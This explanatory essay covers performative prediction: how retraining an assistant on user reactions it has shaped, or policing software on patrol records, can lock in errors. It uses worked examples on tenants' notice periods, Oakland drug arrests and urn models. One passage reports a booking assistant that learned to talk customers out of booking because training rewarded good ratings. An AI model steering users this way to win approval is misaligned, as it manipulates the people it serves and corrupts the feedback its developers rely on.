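Kongsilp recommends learning from a user's verdict only when the user could check the result, and adding verified outcomes where they exist. Later events, such as a returned purchase or a cancelled booking, could also reveal what the user didn't know at the time. For a tenant, such an event might be a landlord's demand for another month's rent. But self-distillation pairs each answer only with the next message. If the tenant mentions the demand weeks later in a new conversation, a developer would have to link the two conversations before the model could learn that "30 days" was wrong.

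## When a model learns from reactions it has caused

When a developer retrains an assistant on users' reactions, the assistant has already influenced the data. Lenders face a similar problem. A bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely, and the bank's next model then learns from any default. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) develops a mathematical theory of *performative predictions*, which change the outcomes they predict.

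The change can make a prediction come true or make it false. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, give two hospital examples. If a model predicts that a patient will die, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient dies. If a model predicts that a discharged patient will soon return, the hospital may arrange follow-up care that keeps the patient well, and the prediction turns out false. An assistant's effect on its users' expectations tends to confirm its answers.

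The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that nobody could publish a reliable economic forecast, because people would react to it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also called *Performative Prediction*, describe how Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon answered him in the 1950s. The three showed that at least one possible forecast will come true even after publication, as long as the outcome never jumps when the forecast changes slightly. Suppose a candidate would win 30% of the vote after a forecast of 0%, and 80% after a forecast of 100%. As the forecast rises from 0% to 100%, the result starts above it and ends below it, so the two must be equal at some point.

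### Stable models and optimal models

Perdomo and colleagues write *θ* for a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions. *D*(*θ*) is the distribution of data that appears once people are using that model. The loss ℓ(*z*; *θ*) measures how badly the model does on one example *z*. A model's *performative risk* is its average loss on the data that it brings about itself:

PR(*θ*) = average of ℓ(*z*; *θ*), with *z* drawn from *D*(*θ*)

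In ordinary machine learning, the data stay the same whichever model the developer chooses. Here *θ* appears twice, because changing the model changes both the predictions and the data.

Developers usually respond to changing data by retraining. In the theory, each new model is the one that would have done best on the data its predecessor produced:

*θ*ₜ₊₁ = the *θ* with the lowest average ℓ(*z*; *θ*), with *z* drawn from *D*(*θ*ₜ)

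A model is *performatively stable* if retraining it on the data it has influenced returns the same model. It is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that neither property implies the other in general.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. Each toss comes with a clue *X*, which is either +1 or −1. The model predicts heads with probability ½ + *θX*, and the actual probability is ½ + *μX* + *εθX*. Here *μ* is the coin's own bias, and *ε* is how strongly the prediction influences the outcome. The table shows what happens when *μ* and *ε* are both 0.2 and the clue is +1.

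| Model | *θ* | Predicted chance of heads | Actual chance of heads | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning | 0.20 | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 0.33 | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

Ordinary learning finds the coin's own bias, *μ*, without accounting for the effect of the prediction. Once the model is in use, heads comes up more often than it predicted, so the developer retrains it. Repeated retraining moves the parameter from 0.20 to 0.24, then to 0.248, and toward *μ*/(1 − *ε*) = 0.25. At 0.25, the predictions match the outcomes and retraining changes nothing.

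The optimal value is *μ*/(1 − 2*ε*), or about 0.33. This model overstates the chance of heads by almost seven percentage points, yet its average error is the lowest of the three. The exaggerated prediction makes the coin more lopsided, and a lopsided coin is easier to predict. *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables* (2025) finds more generally that a model that minimises performative risk usually makes biased predictions and shifts the average outcome. The shift may be good or bad. For instance, exaggerating how well a drug works could strengthen its placebo effect.

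### When retraining settles down

The main theorem in Perdomo and colleagues' paper gives conditions under which retraining leads to a single stable model, wherever it starts. The central condition is

*ε* < *γ*/*β*

- *ε*, the sensitivity, limits how far the data move when the model changes. The distance between the data from two models is at most *ε* times the distance between their parameters. The theory measures the distance between data sets by the least "work" it would take to turn one into the other, as if moving piles of earth.
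- *γ* measures how steeply the loss rises as a model moves away from the best fit. When *γ* is large, the data leave little doubt about which model is best.
- *β* measures how much the slope of the loss can change when the data or the model changes. When *β* is large, a small change in the data can pull the best model a long way.

Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most *εβ*/*γ*, so the distance shrinks towards zero if this number is below 1. Perdomo and colleagues also show that each condition is necessary for the guarantee. For each one, they construct a case that violates it and in which retraining never settles.

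In one of their examples, the model's predictions alternate forever. The model predicts a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 0 if the prediction is above one half and 1 if it is below. If the model predicts 1, the outcome is 0, so it is retrained to predict 0. The outcome is then 1, and so on. No stable model exists because the outcome jumps at one half. A traffic app could alternate in a similar way if it predicted a jam on one road, all the drivers avoided that road, and the next version sent them all back.

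Such jumps are common when people act on a cut-off. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, mention schools in Wisconsin, where students whose predicted chance of graduating fell just below a threshold became much more likely to graduate. Their remedy is for the developer to train on all the data so far, rather than only the latest round, which makes the predictions in the alternating example approach one half. More generally, they prove that a random mixture of successive models can be stable however people respond to predictions, even where no single model is.

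Assistants don't fit the original theorem well. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) considers reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a scoring model learns to predict which answers people prefer and the assistant then learns to give answers that score highly. When a developer repeats this process, a small change in the scoring model can greatly change the assistant's behaviour. The sensitivity condition therefore generally fails, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the process will settle.

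### Why stability is a poor sign of quality

Even if the process settles, the result may be bad. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data a stable model produces never give the developer a reason to change it. A different model might do much better, but the developer would have to deploy it to find out.

In an extreme case, a coin lands heads with whatever probability the forecaster announces. If the forecaster announces 50%, half the tosses come up heads, so the forecast is right on average and retraining on the results gives 50% again. But each toss is then as unpredictable as possible. Announcing 100% would have made every toss come up heads and removed all error. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves more generally that predictions can always be made to match the outcomes they influence, but that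 predictions that match perfectly can also have the highest possible performative risk.

In medicine, such a model could harm patients and still look accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer. It builds a model to predict who will survive for six months, and treats only those with the best prospects. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will die sooner, so they no longer get radiotherapy. But these were the patients radiotherapy helped most, because fast-growing tumours respond better to it.

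Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50% of patients with fast-growing tumours used to survive six months and now only 30% do, while survival in the other group stays at 60%. The model now separates the two groups better, so a hospital that monitored only this measure of accuracy would see an improvement. Conversely, a model that leads doctors to save the patients it flagged as high-risk may appear to get worse.

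An assistant's answer can be stable in the same way. If every tenant has learned "30 days" from the assistant, training on objections won't change the answer, just as it wouldn't if the answer were true.

### A small model of pushback

A simple model shows how an assistant's influence could weaken correction. It is an illustration, with no data behind it. Let *T* be the true answer, *m* the assistant's accumulated belief, and *a* the assistant's influence on what users expect. If *a* is 0, users rely entirely on independent evidence, and if it is 1, they rely entirely on the assistant. The average user's expectation is

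*e* = (1 − *a*)*T* + *am*

Suppose the law requires 60 days' notice and the assistant's estimate is 30. Tenants expect 45 days on average if the assistant's influence is 0.5, and 31.5 days if it is 0.95.

Now suppose the developer asks all users what they expect, and trains the assistant to give the average. The assistant's new belief is *e*, and its new error is

*e* − *T* = *a*(*m* − *T*)

So each round multiplies the error by *a*. After ten rounds, 0.1% of the original error remains if *a* is 0.5, but 60% remains if *a* is 0.95. In the second case the assistant would be telling tenants to give about 42 days' notice.

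With an influence of 0.95, halving an error takes about 14 rounds. At the pace of OpenAI's major updates to GPT-4o, 14 rounds would take almost three years. Retraining more often would not necessarily help, because a round ends only once users have adjusted their expectations to the assistant's new answer.

Developers seldom know what satisfied users expected, though. They mostly hear from users who object. Suppose users object only if the answer differs from their expectation by more than some amount *c*. The difference they notice is

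*m* − *e* = (1 − *a*)(*m* − *T*)

This is smaller than the real error whenever the assistant has any influence, so users don't object to errors of up to *c*/(1 − *a*). If *c* is 0.1 (a tenth of the right figure), the largest unchallenged error grows from 0.1 to 0.5 as *a* rises from 0 to 0.8.

| Influence *a* | Tenants' average expectation at first | Error left after ten rounds of learning the average | Largest error that draws no objection |
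|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 days | 0% | 6 days |
| 0.5 | 45 days | 0.1% | 12 days |
| 0.8 | 36 days | 11% | 30 days |
| 0.95 | 31.5 days | 60% | 120 days |

With an influence of 0.8, tenants who would have objected to an error of more than 6 days now accept errors of up to 30 days. They still object to larger errors, but correction stops before the answer is right. If the assistant starts at 10 days and changes its answer to the tenants' average expectation whenever they object, it moves to 20, then 28, then 34.4 days. That last answer is within 6 days of what tenants expect, so they stop objecting, even though it is still almost 26 days too low.

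The threshold result depends on all users being alike. If 80% of tenants rely wholly on the assistant and 20% have read the law, the average expectation is the same as if the assistant had an influence of 0.8 on every tenant. But the 20% expect exactly 60 days and can still object to "30 days". An informed minority can keep an error visible even when the average expectation implies that nobody would notice it, if the developer investigates their objections rather than just counting them.

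### Does the truth win in the end?

In the version of the model where the assistant learns every user's expectation, any influence below 1 eventually lets the truth through. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, proves a more general result of this kind. In his basic model the average outcome is

*α* × (stable signal) + *β* × (model's prediction)

The stable signal is the part of the outcome that the model cannot affect. Setting *α* to 1 − *a* and *β* to *a* gives the rule for expectations used above. In Hardt's example, a click depends 90% on where a platform displays an item and 10% on the item's quality, yet repeated training still settles on quality.

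The result can hold even if the model's influence is far stronger than the signal. When *β* is 1 or more, plain retraining doesn't settle, but the developer can add a penalty that keeps predictions small. The predictions then rank the options correctly, although their absolute size may be wrong. That would be enough to choose which video to show first, but a tenant needs the actual number of days.

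This is probably the best theoretical reason for optimism about feedback from users, but it has important limits. First, retraining settles on what users would have believed without the assistant, which may be wrong. If the web pages and leaflets that tenants consult are out of date, tenants would expect 30 days even without the assistant, and retraining will settle on 30.

The assistant's influence may also grow as people rely on it more. Hardt derives a condition for this sort of case in analysing language models that learn partly from their own output. If a share *λ* of the training text comes from the previous model and the rest is fresh text of high quality, each round multiplies the gap between the model and the fresh text by *λ*. When the share of fresh text shrinks over time, the gap disappears only if the sum of the fresh shares over all rounds grows without limit.

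The same arithmetic applies to users' expectations. Suppose independent evidence has a weight of one half in the first round, a quarter in the second, an eighth in the third, and so on. The weights add up to only 1, and about 29% of the original error remains permanently. Tenants always give independent evidence some weight, but that weight falls too quickly to correct the whole error.

Old data can also slow the correction. If 10% of the text is fresh each round and the developer discards older text, the gap shrinks by a tenth each round. If the developer keeps everything and adds new text in the same proportions, the gap after *t* rounds is roughly proportional to *t* to the power −0.1. Halving the gap left after ten rounds would then take about ten thousand rounds in total. Keeping old data preserves the early errors here, although it helped in the alternating example by damping the swings.

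Hardt also shows that a developer may not need to wait, because in his basic model two successive updates are enough to work out the model's influence and the stable signal. If the assistant's belief moves from 30 to 45 and then to 52.5 days, the second change (7.5 days) is half the first (15 days), so the influence is 0.5. The signal is then (45 − 0.5 × 30) ÷ 0.5, which is 60 days.

The calculation is most sensitive to measurement error when influence is strong. At an influence of 0.95, the belief moves by 1.5 days and then by 1.425. If the developer measured the second change as 1.4 days, the estimate of the signal would drop from 60 days to 52.5. The method also assumes that neither the influence nor the signal changes between updates, and a new law would break that assumption.

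### Facts, tastes and customs

The law on notice periods does not depend on what an assistant tells people. Influence can delay or block correction of the assistant's answer, but somebody can still look up the right one. The biased coin is different because the prediction changes the outcome. The stable model's 75% correctly predicts how often the coin now comes up heads, even though the rate would be 70% without any influence.

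If an assistant's short emails lead people to prefer short emails, it gives them what they now want by continuing to write them. Their approval is accurate evidence of their present taste, but it can't show whether they are better off than they were with their earlier taste. Retraining also has no fixed target to return to unless some of the earlier preference survives.

The answers to some questions depend on both fact and custom. For example, where landlords and tenants can agree their own notice period, an assistant that keeps answering "one month" may lead more of them to put one month in their agreements. The answer will then be right for those tenants, but still wrong for everyone without such an agreement.

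Hardt and Mendler-Dünner acknowledge that their framework doesn't adequately capture a deeper kind of influence, which the philosopher Ian Hacking called the looping effect. Hacking argued that classifying people creates and changes the social categories themselves. An assistant that gave people new words for their troubles might have this effect. Comparing its answers with a fixed truth would then miss much of what had changed.

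### Learning and steering

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways to lower performative risk. *Learning* means fitting the current data better. *Steering* means moving the data to where prediction is easier. Suppose a developer is using a model *φ* and considers replacing it with *θ*. The new model's performative risk is the sum of two parts:

PR(*θ*) = [loss of *θ* on *φ*'s data] + [loss of *θ* on its own data − loss of *θ* on *φ*'s data]

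The first part reflects learning, and the second reflects steering. In the coin example, a developer might replace the stable model (0.25) with the optimal one (0.33). On past tosses the new model looks worse, because its average error is 0.194 against 0.188. Once it is in use, the coin becomes more lopsided and the error falls to 0.183. A developer who tests both models on live tosses will make this change, but one who only fits past data never will.

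The developer of an assistant can also reduce objections in two ways, by improving the answers or by changing what users expect and want. The second can happen without the developer intending to manipulate anyone. Williams and colleagues' booking assistant learned to talk customers out of booking because training rewarded whatever led to good ratings. A live test that keeps the version with fewer complaints could likewise favour the familiar "30 days" over the new legal figure.

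How much a developer can gain by steering depends on how far it can move people. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define a firm's *performative power* as the largest average change in people's data that it could cause by any action open to it:

*P* = maximum over actions *f* of the average distance between *z*(*u*) and *z*_f(*u*)

Here *z*(*u*) is the current data on person *u*, and *z*_f(*u*) is the data there would be if the firm took action *f*. For an assistant, *z* could be the notice period a tenant expects. With an influence of 0.8 in the small model, changing the assistant's answer from 60 to 30 days moves the average expectation by 24 days, so the firm's power over this belief is at least 24 days.

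Hardt and colleagues prove that a firm with little power can gain little by steering. If it only learns from past data, its performative risk is at most 4*LP* above the lowest possible, where *P* is the firm's power and *L* measures how quickly the loss changes with the data. In their model of a market, a monopoly has the most power, and a firm has more power if it can treat each person differently. Two firms that offer perfect substitutes can have no power, because users can switch.

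Competition may protect beliefs less well than that suggests. Users switch when they notice a service is worse, but a tenant who believes the answer is "30 days" has no reason to leave an assistant that agrees. A separate problem is that many users who share one assistant may all make the same mistake.

### Measuring an assistant's influence

A researcher can put a lower limit on performative power by measuring the effect of any single action. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner cite an online experiment where consistently moving the top search result down changed its traffic by as much as 66%. They also sketch how much a search engine could affect a site's traffic. If 80% of the site's search visitors came from Google, and 70% of those came when the site was one of the top two results, Google could influence about 30% of the site's search visitors, allowing for a somewhat weaker effect in second place.

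An assistant's influence is hard to separate from everything else that shapes what users think. Suppose every tenant who asks gets the answer "30 days", and most of them later expect 30 days. The records look the same whether the assistant taught them the figure or they knew it from before the law changed.

In *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022), Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang study when an analyst can tell such explanations apart. The analyst records each prediction, the person's characteristics and the eventual outcome, then trains a second model to forecast the outcome from the prediction and all the recorded characteristics. If this works, the second model can estimate what would happen if the system made a prediction it has never made for that person.

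Analysts need to record predictions, but that isn't enough. If people with the same characteristics always receive the same prediction, analysts can't compare similar people who received different ones. In a test on partly simulated income data, including the prediction under these conditions made the forecasts worse than leaving it out.

When the researchers added even small random changes to the predictions, the second model could recover the predictions' effect. It could also do so without randomness in some cases, such as when predictions fell into separate classes. An analyst can then compare people just above a cut-off with people just below it, who are almost alike but receive different predictions. The cases without randomness need further assumptions about how the prediction and the person's characteristics combine.

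An assistant's answers already vary somewhat at random, so tenants who ask the same question may get "30 days" or "60 days". The developer can measure the assistant's influence by recording which answer each tenant got, asking them some weeks later what they expect, and comparing the two groups. For instance, if the groups expected 36 and 60 days on average, a 30-day difference in the answer would have moved expectations by 24 days, which gives an influence of 0.8.

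Randomisation raises an ethical problem. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues point out that a bank would have to assign interest rates at random to learn how they affect repayment. A developer should not give tenants a legal figure it knows to be false, but it could randomly vary harmless details, such as whether the answer opens with the figure or a link to the statute. That would show how presentation affects later expectations, but not the full effect of a wrong answer.

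The method also assumes that a prediction about one person does not affect anyone else. Tenants talk to each other, so someone who read "60 days" may have heard "30 days" from a friend who read the other answer. Such conversations would make the two groups' expectations more alike, so the analyst would underestimate the assistant's influence.

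## Predictive policing: what outside reports can correct

Retraining can correct a model if enough of its data comes from a source it doesn't influence. Predictive policing offers a way to study this. Police forces use software to forecast where crime will happen, then send patrols there. The crimes that officers find on these patrols, called *discovered incidents*, therefore depend on the forecast. Residents can report a crime from anywhere, so *reported incidents* are, at least in principle, independent of it. Developers hope user pushback will give an assistant the same kind of outside correction.

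The best-known system, PredPol, grew out of a collaboration around 2010 between the Los Angeles police and the University of California, Los Angeles. As R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* explains, it is based on a model of earthquake aftershocks, so each recorded crime temporarily raises the forecast for the area nearby. The software divides a map into boxes about 500 feet across and selects the riskiest. It learns only from crimes that police find or hear about.

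### Drug crime in Oakland

To find out whether such a system would go wrong, a researcher needs an estimate of crime that doesn't come from the police. Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, made such an estimate for drug crime in Oakland, California. They combined a national health survey on drug use with a synthetic population, a set of simulated residents who match the city's demographics. By this estimate, drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city. But police had recorded about 200 times as many drug arrests in two clusters of mostly non-white, low-income neighbourhoods as elsewhere.

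Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011. It would have targeted Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was about equal in the two groups. In this run the patrols had no effect on the records, so the result shows only that the algorithm copied a bias in its data.

To produce a feedback loop, they ran it again and added 20% to the crimes observed wherever the algorithm had sent a patrol. The extra crimes went into the next day's data, and the algorithm predicted with increasing confidence that crime was concentrated in the places it had already targeted.

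The 20% was an assumption, and drug crime is an unusual case. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021) point out in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* that PredPol has said it uses neither drug offences nor arrests. Lum had answered a similar objection in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016), arguing that residents' reports also vary between neighbourhoods and that the loop would arise even if the data were representative at the start.

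### Balls in an urn

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, explain why the loop arises with a model of one police officer and two areas. An urn contains red balls for area A and black balls for area B. Each day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and goes to the matching area. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn. The mix of colours represents the system's estimate of where crime happens. Ensign and colleagues assume that the officer finds crime at the true rate of whichever area they visit, so no prejudice enters the data.

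Suppose the two areas have the same crime rate, and the urn starts with one ball of each colour. If the officer happens to find the first crime in A, the urn holds two red balls and one black, and the officer now has a two-in-three chance of going to A. The share of red balls eventually settles, but early luck affects where. The final share is a random draw from a beta distribution, which depends on the starting balls. With one ball of each colour, every final share from 0% to 100% is equally likely.

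The more data an urn model starts with, the more strongly those data determine the outcome. The two Oakland areas with the most drug records had 609 and 379. Even if their true crime rates were equal, a model starting with those numbers would keep sending about 62% of patrols to the first area indefinitely, give or take three points.

Now suppose that a visit to A finds a crime 10% of the time and a visit to B 11% of the time. B should get about 52% of the patrols. If the officer starts by dividing visits equally, B supplies 52.4% of the new balls, so its share rises above half. By the time B gets 90% of the visits, it supplies 90.8% of the new balls. Because B's share of the new balls always exceeds its share of the old ones, its overall share keeps rising. Ensign and colleagues prove that B's share of the patrols tends to 100%, even though its crime rate is only one percentage point higher.

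This result describes the long run, which can be extremely long. The number of red balls grows roughly as the number of black balls to the power 10/11. For A's share to fall from one half to one tenth, the number of black balls would have to grow about 30-billion-fold. The loop runs much faster if crime rates differ more and the system discards old records, as PredPol does. Ensign and colleagues simulated the two Oakland areas with a 1% chance that each ball would disappear after each round. Over 1,000 simulated days, the simulation converged on sending the whole force to the busier area.

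### Adding residents' reports

Residents of both areas can also report crimes, wherever the officer happens to be. Let *w*_d be the weight of discovered incidents in the data and *w*_r the weight of reported ones, with the two adding up to 1. Let *d* be the rate at which a visiting officer discovers crime in an area, and *r* the rate at which residents report it. In the long run, area A's share of the patrols is

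*x** = *ν* − √( *ν*² − *w*_r *r*_A ÷ [*w*_d (*d*_B − *d*_A)] )

where *ν* = ½ + *w*_r (*r*_A + *r*_B) ÷ [2*w*_d (*d*_B − *d*_A)].

The estimated number of drug incidents per day was 2.82 in the quieter of the two Oakland areas and 3.69 in the busier one. Let A be the quieter area, give reports and discoveries equal weight, and assume that both occur at the true rates. Then *ν* is about 4.241 and the fraction under the root is about 3.241, so

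*x** = 4.241 − √(17.989 − 3.241) = 0.401

The quieter area gets 40.1% of the patrols and the busier one 59.9%. The right share for the busier area is 3.69 ÷ (3.69 + 2.82), or 56.7%.

The system stays at 59.9% because the patrols produce records that support the same split. At that share, the busier area adds about 2.95 weighted records a day and the quieter one about 1.98, so the busier area accounts for 59.9% of the total. In terms of retraining theory, the model is stable but not correct.

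Reports remove most of the error, though Ensign and colleagues stress that they do not remove all of it. Without reports, the busier area would get 100%. In the example with rates of 10% and 11%, equally weighted reports would bring B's share down to 53.6%, close to the correct 52.4%. If users' objections were as independent as these reports, an assistant's developer could be fairly optimistic.

Ensign and colleagues suspect that this independence makes their result look better than it would be in practice. Some residents may report a crime only because an officer is nearby. Such a report behaves like a discovery, so its weight belongs in *w*_d. The table applies their formula to the same two areas with different degrees of independence; they did not publish the resulting shares.

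| Reports that arise only where patrols go | *w*_d | *w*_r | Busier area's share of patrols (right share: 56.7%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 59.9% |
| Half | 0.75 | 0.25 | 65.7% |
| Nine in ten | 0.95 | 0.05 | 86.4% |
| All | 1.00 | 0 | 100% |

The busier area's share rises by about six percentage points when the first half of the reports lose their independence, and by almost fourteen when the last tenth do. Even a few independent reports keep the system away from the extreme, much as a minority of tenants who have read the law can keep an error visible.

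In a more realistic simulation, reports also did not stop the loop. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) used Baltimore crime records to simulate 300 days of patrols. In half of the settings, residents reported 40% of crimes in every neighbourhood. In one example with such reports and 40 officers, patrols were more concentrated on the last day than on the first.

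Ordinary hot-spot policing, which sends officers to places with many recent crimes, had similar problems. PredPol was usually fairer and more accurate over the 300 days, but its bias grew faster. In some settings the systems sent more police to white neighbourhoods, the reverse of the pattern in Oakland, so the direction of the bias seems to depend on the city and its records.

### Discounting what the patrols found

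Ensign and colleagues propose giving discovered incidents less weight the more often officers visit the area. If an officer spends 900 of 1,000 days in area A, where the crime rate is 10%, and the other 100 in area B, where it is 11%, the officer will find about 90 crimes in A and 11 in B. A then looks about eight times as dangerous. Dividing each count by the share of days spent there gives 90 ÷ 0.9 = 100 for A and 11 ÷ 0.1 = 110 for B, which matches the true ratio.

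Statisticians call this Horvitz–Thompson weighting, after two authors who described it for surveys in 1952. Ensign and colleagues use a version that discards records at random. If the officer goes to A 90% of the time, the system drops 90% of the crimes found in A and 10% of those found in B. The system doesn't need to drop any residents' reports, because they don't depend on where the officer went.

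The repair changes only the input data, so a police force could use it without access to the software's workings. In year-long simulations of PredPol itself, the unrepaired forecasts varied widely between runs. The repaired forecasts varied around the correct share but were still noisy.

To use this weighting, a force must know how likely it was to patrol each area. If the officer visits an area one day in a hundred, each crime found there counts a hundred times, so one chance find can distort the estimate. If the officer never visits an area, there are no finds to weight. Forces may not have the necessary records, because officers don't always go where the software sends them.

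The repair can still help when reports depend on patrols. If all the reports arise only where patrols go but the system treats them as independent, the same formula gives the busier Oakland area 59.9% of the patrols with correctly weighted discoveries, compared with 100% without the repair. The weighted discoveries then correct the allocation in place of independent reports. This holds only if officers discover crime at its true rate wherever they go.

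### Areas that report less

Reports also have to reflect actual crime accurately, and even those that don't depend on police patrols may not. Akpinar and colleagues simulated crime in Bogotá, Colombia, using a survey of about 10,000 residents. In the district of Usaquén, 18% of people had been victims of crime within six months, the highest rate in the city, but only 13% of victims had told the police. In the district of Kennedy, 13% of people had been victims, and 28% of victims had told the police.

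Akpinar and colleagues trained a model like PredPol's on the reports alone, so patrols had no influence on the data. On average, it assigned Usaquén only 20.4% of the hot spots the district should have had, and Kennedy 126.1%. They then divided each forecast by the district's reporting rate. This brought the number of hot spots closer to the truth, but many were in the wrong places, because a rate for a whole district doesn't show which streets the missing reports would have come from.

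A crime enters the records only if a resident reports it and the police accept the report. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) cites research on Kensington, where police tended to accept complaints from middle-class residents and reject those from white working-class residents, and where racially mixed communities were less willing to complain. Objections to an assistant are filtered in similar ways, since many users never object and Llama-2 was more likely to accept valid corrections from users it took to be educated.

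### The same repair for an assistant

For an assistant, the equivalent of a patrol record would be a record of which users had already encountered its answer. When a tenant says "30 days" because the assistant said so, that reply is like a crime found by a patrol that the software sent. To estimate what tenants would expect without the assistant, a developer could count only tenants who had never encountered its answer, and give more weight to those from groups where few such tenants remain.

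Suppose 500 tenants use the assistant often, and 10% of them have not seen its answer about notice periods. Another 500 use it rarely, and half of them have not seen it. The developer would have 50 tenants who have not seen the answer from the first group and 250 from the second. Counting each of the 50 ten times and each of the 250 twice restores each group's weight to 500 people.

In practice the developer would not know these percentages, because it can't tell from its logs who got the answer secondhand. If every frequent user has come across the answer, no weight can recover what they would have thought without it. The method also assumes that, within each group, people who have come across the answer would otherwise have had the same expectations as those who haven't.

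A developer could more easily apply the idea to its own checks, because it sets, and therefore knows, the probability that each answer is checked. If staff look up the law only when users object, they will find errors mainly where users object, just as patrols find crime mainly where they go. Suppose, with invented numbers, that users dispute 1,000 answers out of 100,000. Staff check all of those and find 200 errors. They also check a random 1% of the other 99,000 answers and find 30 errors. Because they checked only one in 100 of the undisputed answers, those answers contain about 3,000 errors in total, 15 times as many as the disputed ones.

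### What patrols do to crime and to reports

In the urn model, patrols affect which crimes police discover, but not how much crime there is or how much residents report. Field studies suggest that patrols or other police activity can affect both.

Jabri (2023), in *Algorithmic Policing*, studied an American jurisdiction of more than a million people that used PredPol. On 20 November 2019, the jurisdiction added two kinds of burglary to the crimes behind its daytime forecasts, which changed the boxes that officers saw. PredPol kept calculating the old boxes in the background, so Jabri could compare boxes that officers were told to patrol with similar boxes that they never saw.

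| Outcome, per 1,000 boxes in a shift | Average in PredPol boxes | Estimated effect of directing patrols there |
|---|---|---|
| Serious property and violent crime | 9.3 | −2.9 to −3.1 |
| Calls about shots fired | 0.49 | +0.51 to +0.58 |
| Traffic incidents | 1.7 | +0.8 |

Serious crime fell by about 30% and did not seem to move to neighbouring boxes. Calls about gunfire rose, either because residents are more willing to call when police are near or because officers heard the shots and called them in. The estimated rise is larger than the average number of such calls, so it is easier to believe that calls rose than that they rose by that much. The increase in traffic incidents could more easily be due to chance.

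Both serious crimes and shots-fired calls went into the forecasts, so patrols would have made a box look safer by one measure and more dangerous by the other. Jabri concludes that the direction of the feedback loop depends on the type of crime. The loop should be most likely to reinforce itself for minor offences that nobody records unless an officer is there.

A trial in Brooklyn Park, Minnesota, tested more directly whether police activity changes what residents report. The *Brooklyn Park Final Report* describes 42 crime hot spots. The researchers randomly chose half of them for a programme in which officers worked with residents on local problems. The residents officers recruited made more than 700 calls to the police, and on average over a third of those residents had never called before.

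The researchers then measured how far calls exceeded confirmed incidents. This excess grew by a factor of 1.67 where the programme ran and 1.27 elsewhere. The longer period alone would account for a factor of about 1.33, because the programme ran for 16 months and the comparison period for 12. So police work can change how readily people report incidents, but this programme was designed to build trust, and a passing patrol car might not have the same effect.

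The extra reports also affected the evaluation of the programme. *Building Collective Action at Crime Hot Spots* found no reliable change in crime in the official figures, but a significant fall after adjusting for the increase in reporting. The adjustment assumes that the extra calls came from a greater willingness to report. If some of them reflected more crime, the true fall was smaller. A later reanalysis, summarised in Crime and Justice Research Alliance's *Re-Analyzing the Results of a Community Policing Study*, found that residents became more likely to report disorder and domestic crimes in particular.

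A police force that judged a programme by the number of reports might therefore have cancelled one that worked, just as the developer in the notice-period example might have withdrawn a correct answer because objections rose. Some modellers now allow for this. *A Path-Dependent Agent-Based Microsimulation of Crime and Violence Reduction Policy Portfolios* (2026) simulates policies in Bolivia, making reporting depend on trust in institutions and tracking crime and reports separately.

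Reports can also fall while the problem gets worse. Ang, Bencsik and colleagues found in *Community Engagement with Law Enforcement after High-Profile Acts of Police Violence* that after the murder of George Floyd, gunshots rose sharply in 13 large American cities while emergency calls declined. National surveys also suggested that mistrust had made victims less likely to go to the police. Users of assistants also sometimes leave instead of objecting.

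None of these studies observed the runaway loop itself, and some evidence counts against it. The Markup, a news organisation, reviewed arrest records from 11 jurisdictions and found the same arrest rates in predicted areas whether or not a prediction was active. However, all but one of the agencies refused to provide enough data to show whether officers had followed the predictions. If officers did not follow them, the unchanged arrest rates are not evidence against the loop. Semsar and colleagues also discuss a randomised trial that found no significant racial difference in arrests between days when an algorithm chose the hot spots and days when human analysts did. The trial did not examine where police would be sent after long use of the algorithm.

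### How an assistant differs from a patrol

Deterrence weakens the analogy. In the urn model, a visit never reduces crime, so nothing counteracts the feedback loop. If real patrols prevent crime, a heavily patrolled area will produce fewer records of serious crime, and the software will send some officers elsewhere. *Police presence, rapid response rates, and crime prevention*, a study of patrol cars in Dallas, estimated that 10% less police presence in a place led to 7% more crime. Research published by the Cato Institute found a relatively small effect for ordinary daily patrols, so it is uncertain how much deterrence counteracts the loop. When an assistant repeats a wrong notice period, nothing comparable corrects it unless tenants suffer for the mistake and report it.

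The two systems also distort their data in opposite ways. Patrols add records, which makes an area with too many patrols look worse than it is. An answer that has misled many people looks better than it is, because the assistant's influence removes objections. In this respect, the case of the misled tenants is more like Usaquén, which has much crime but few reports, than the over-policed parts of Oakland.

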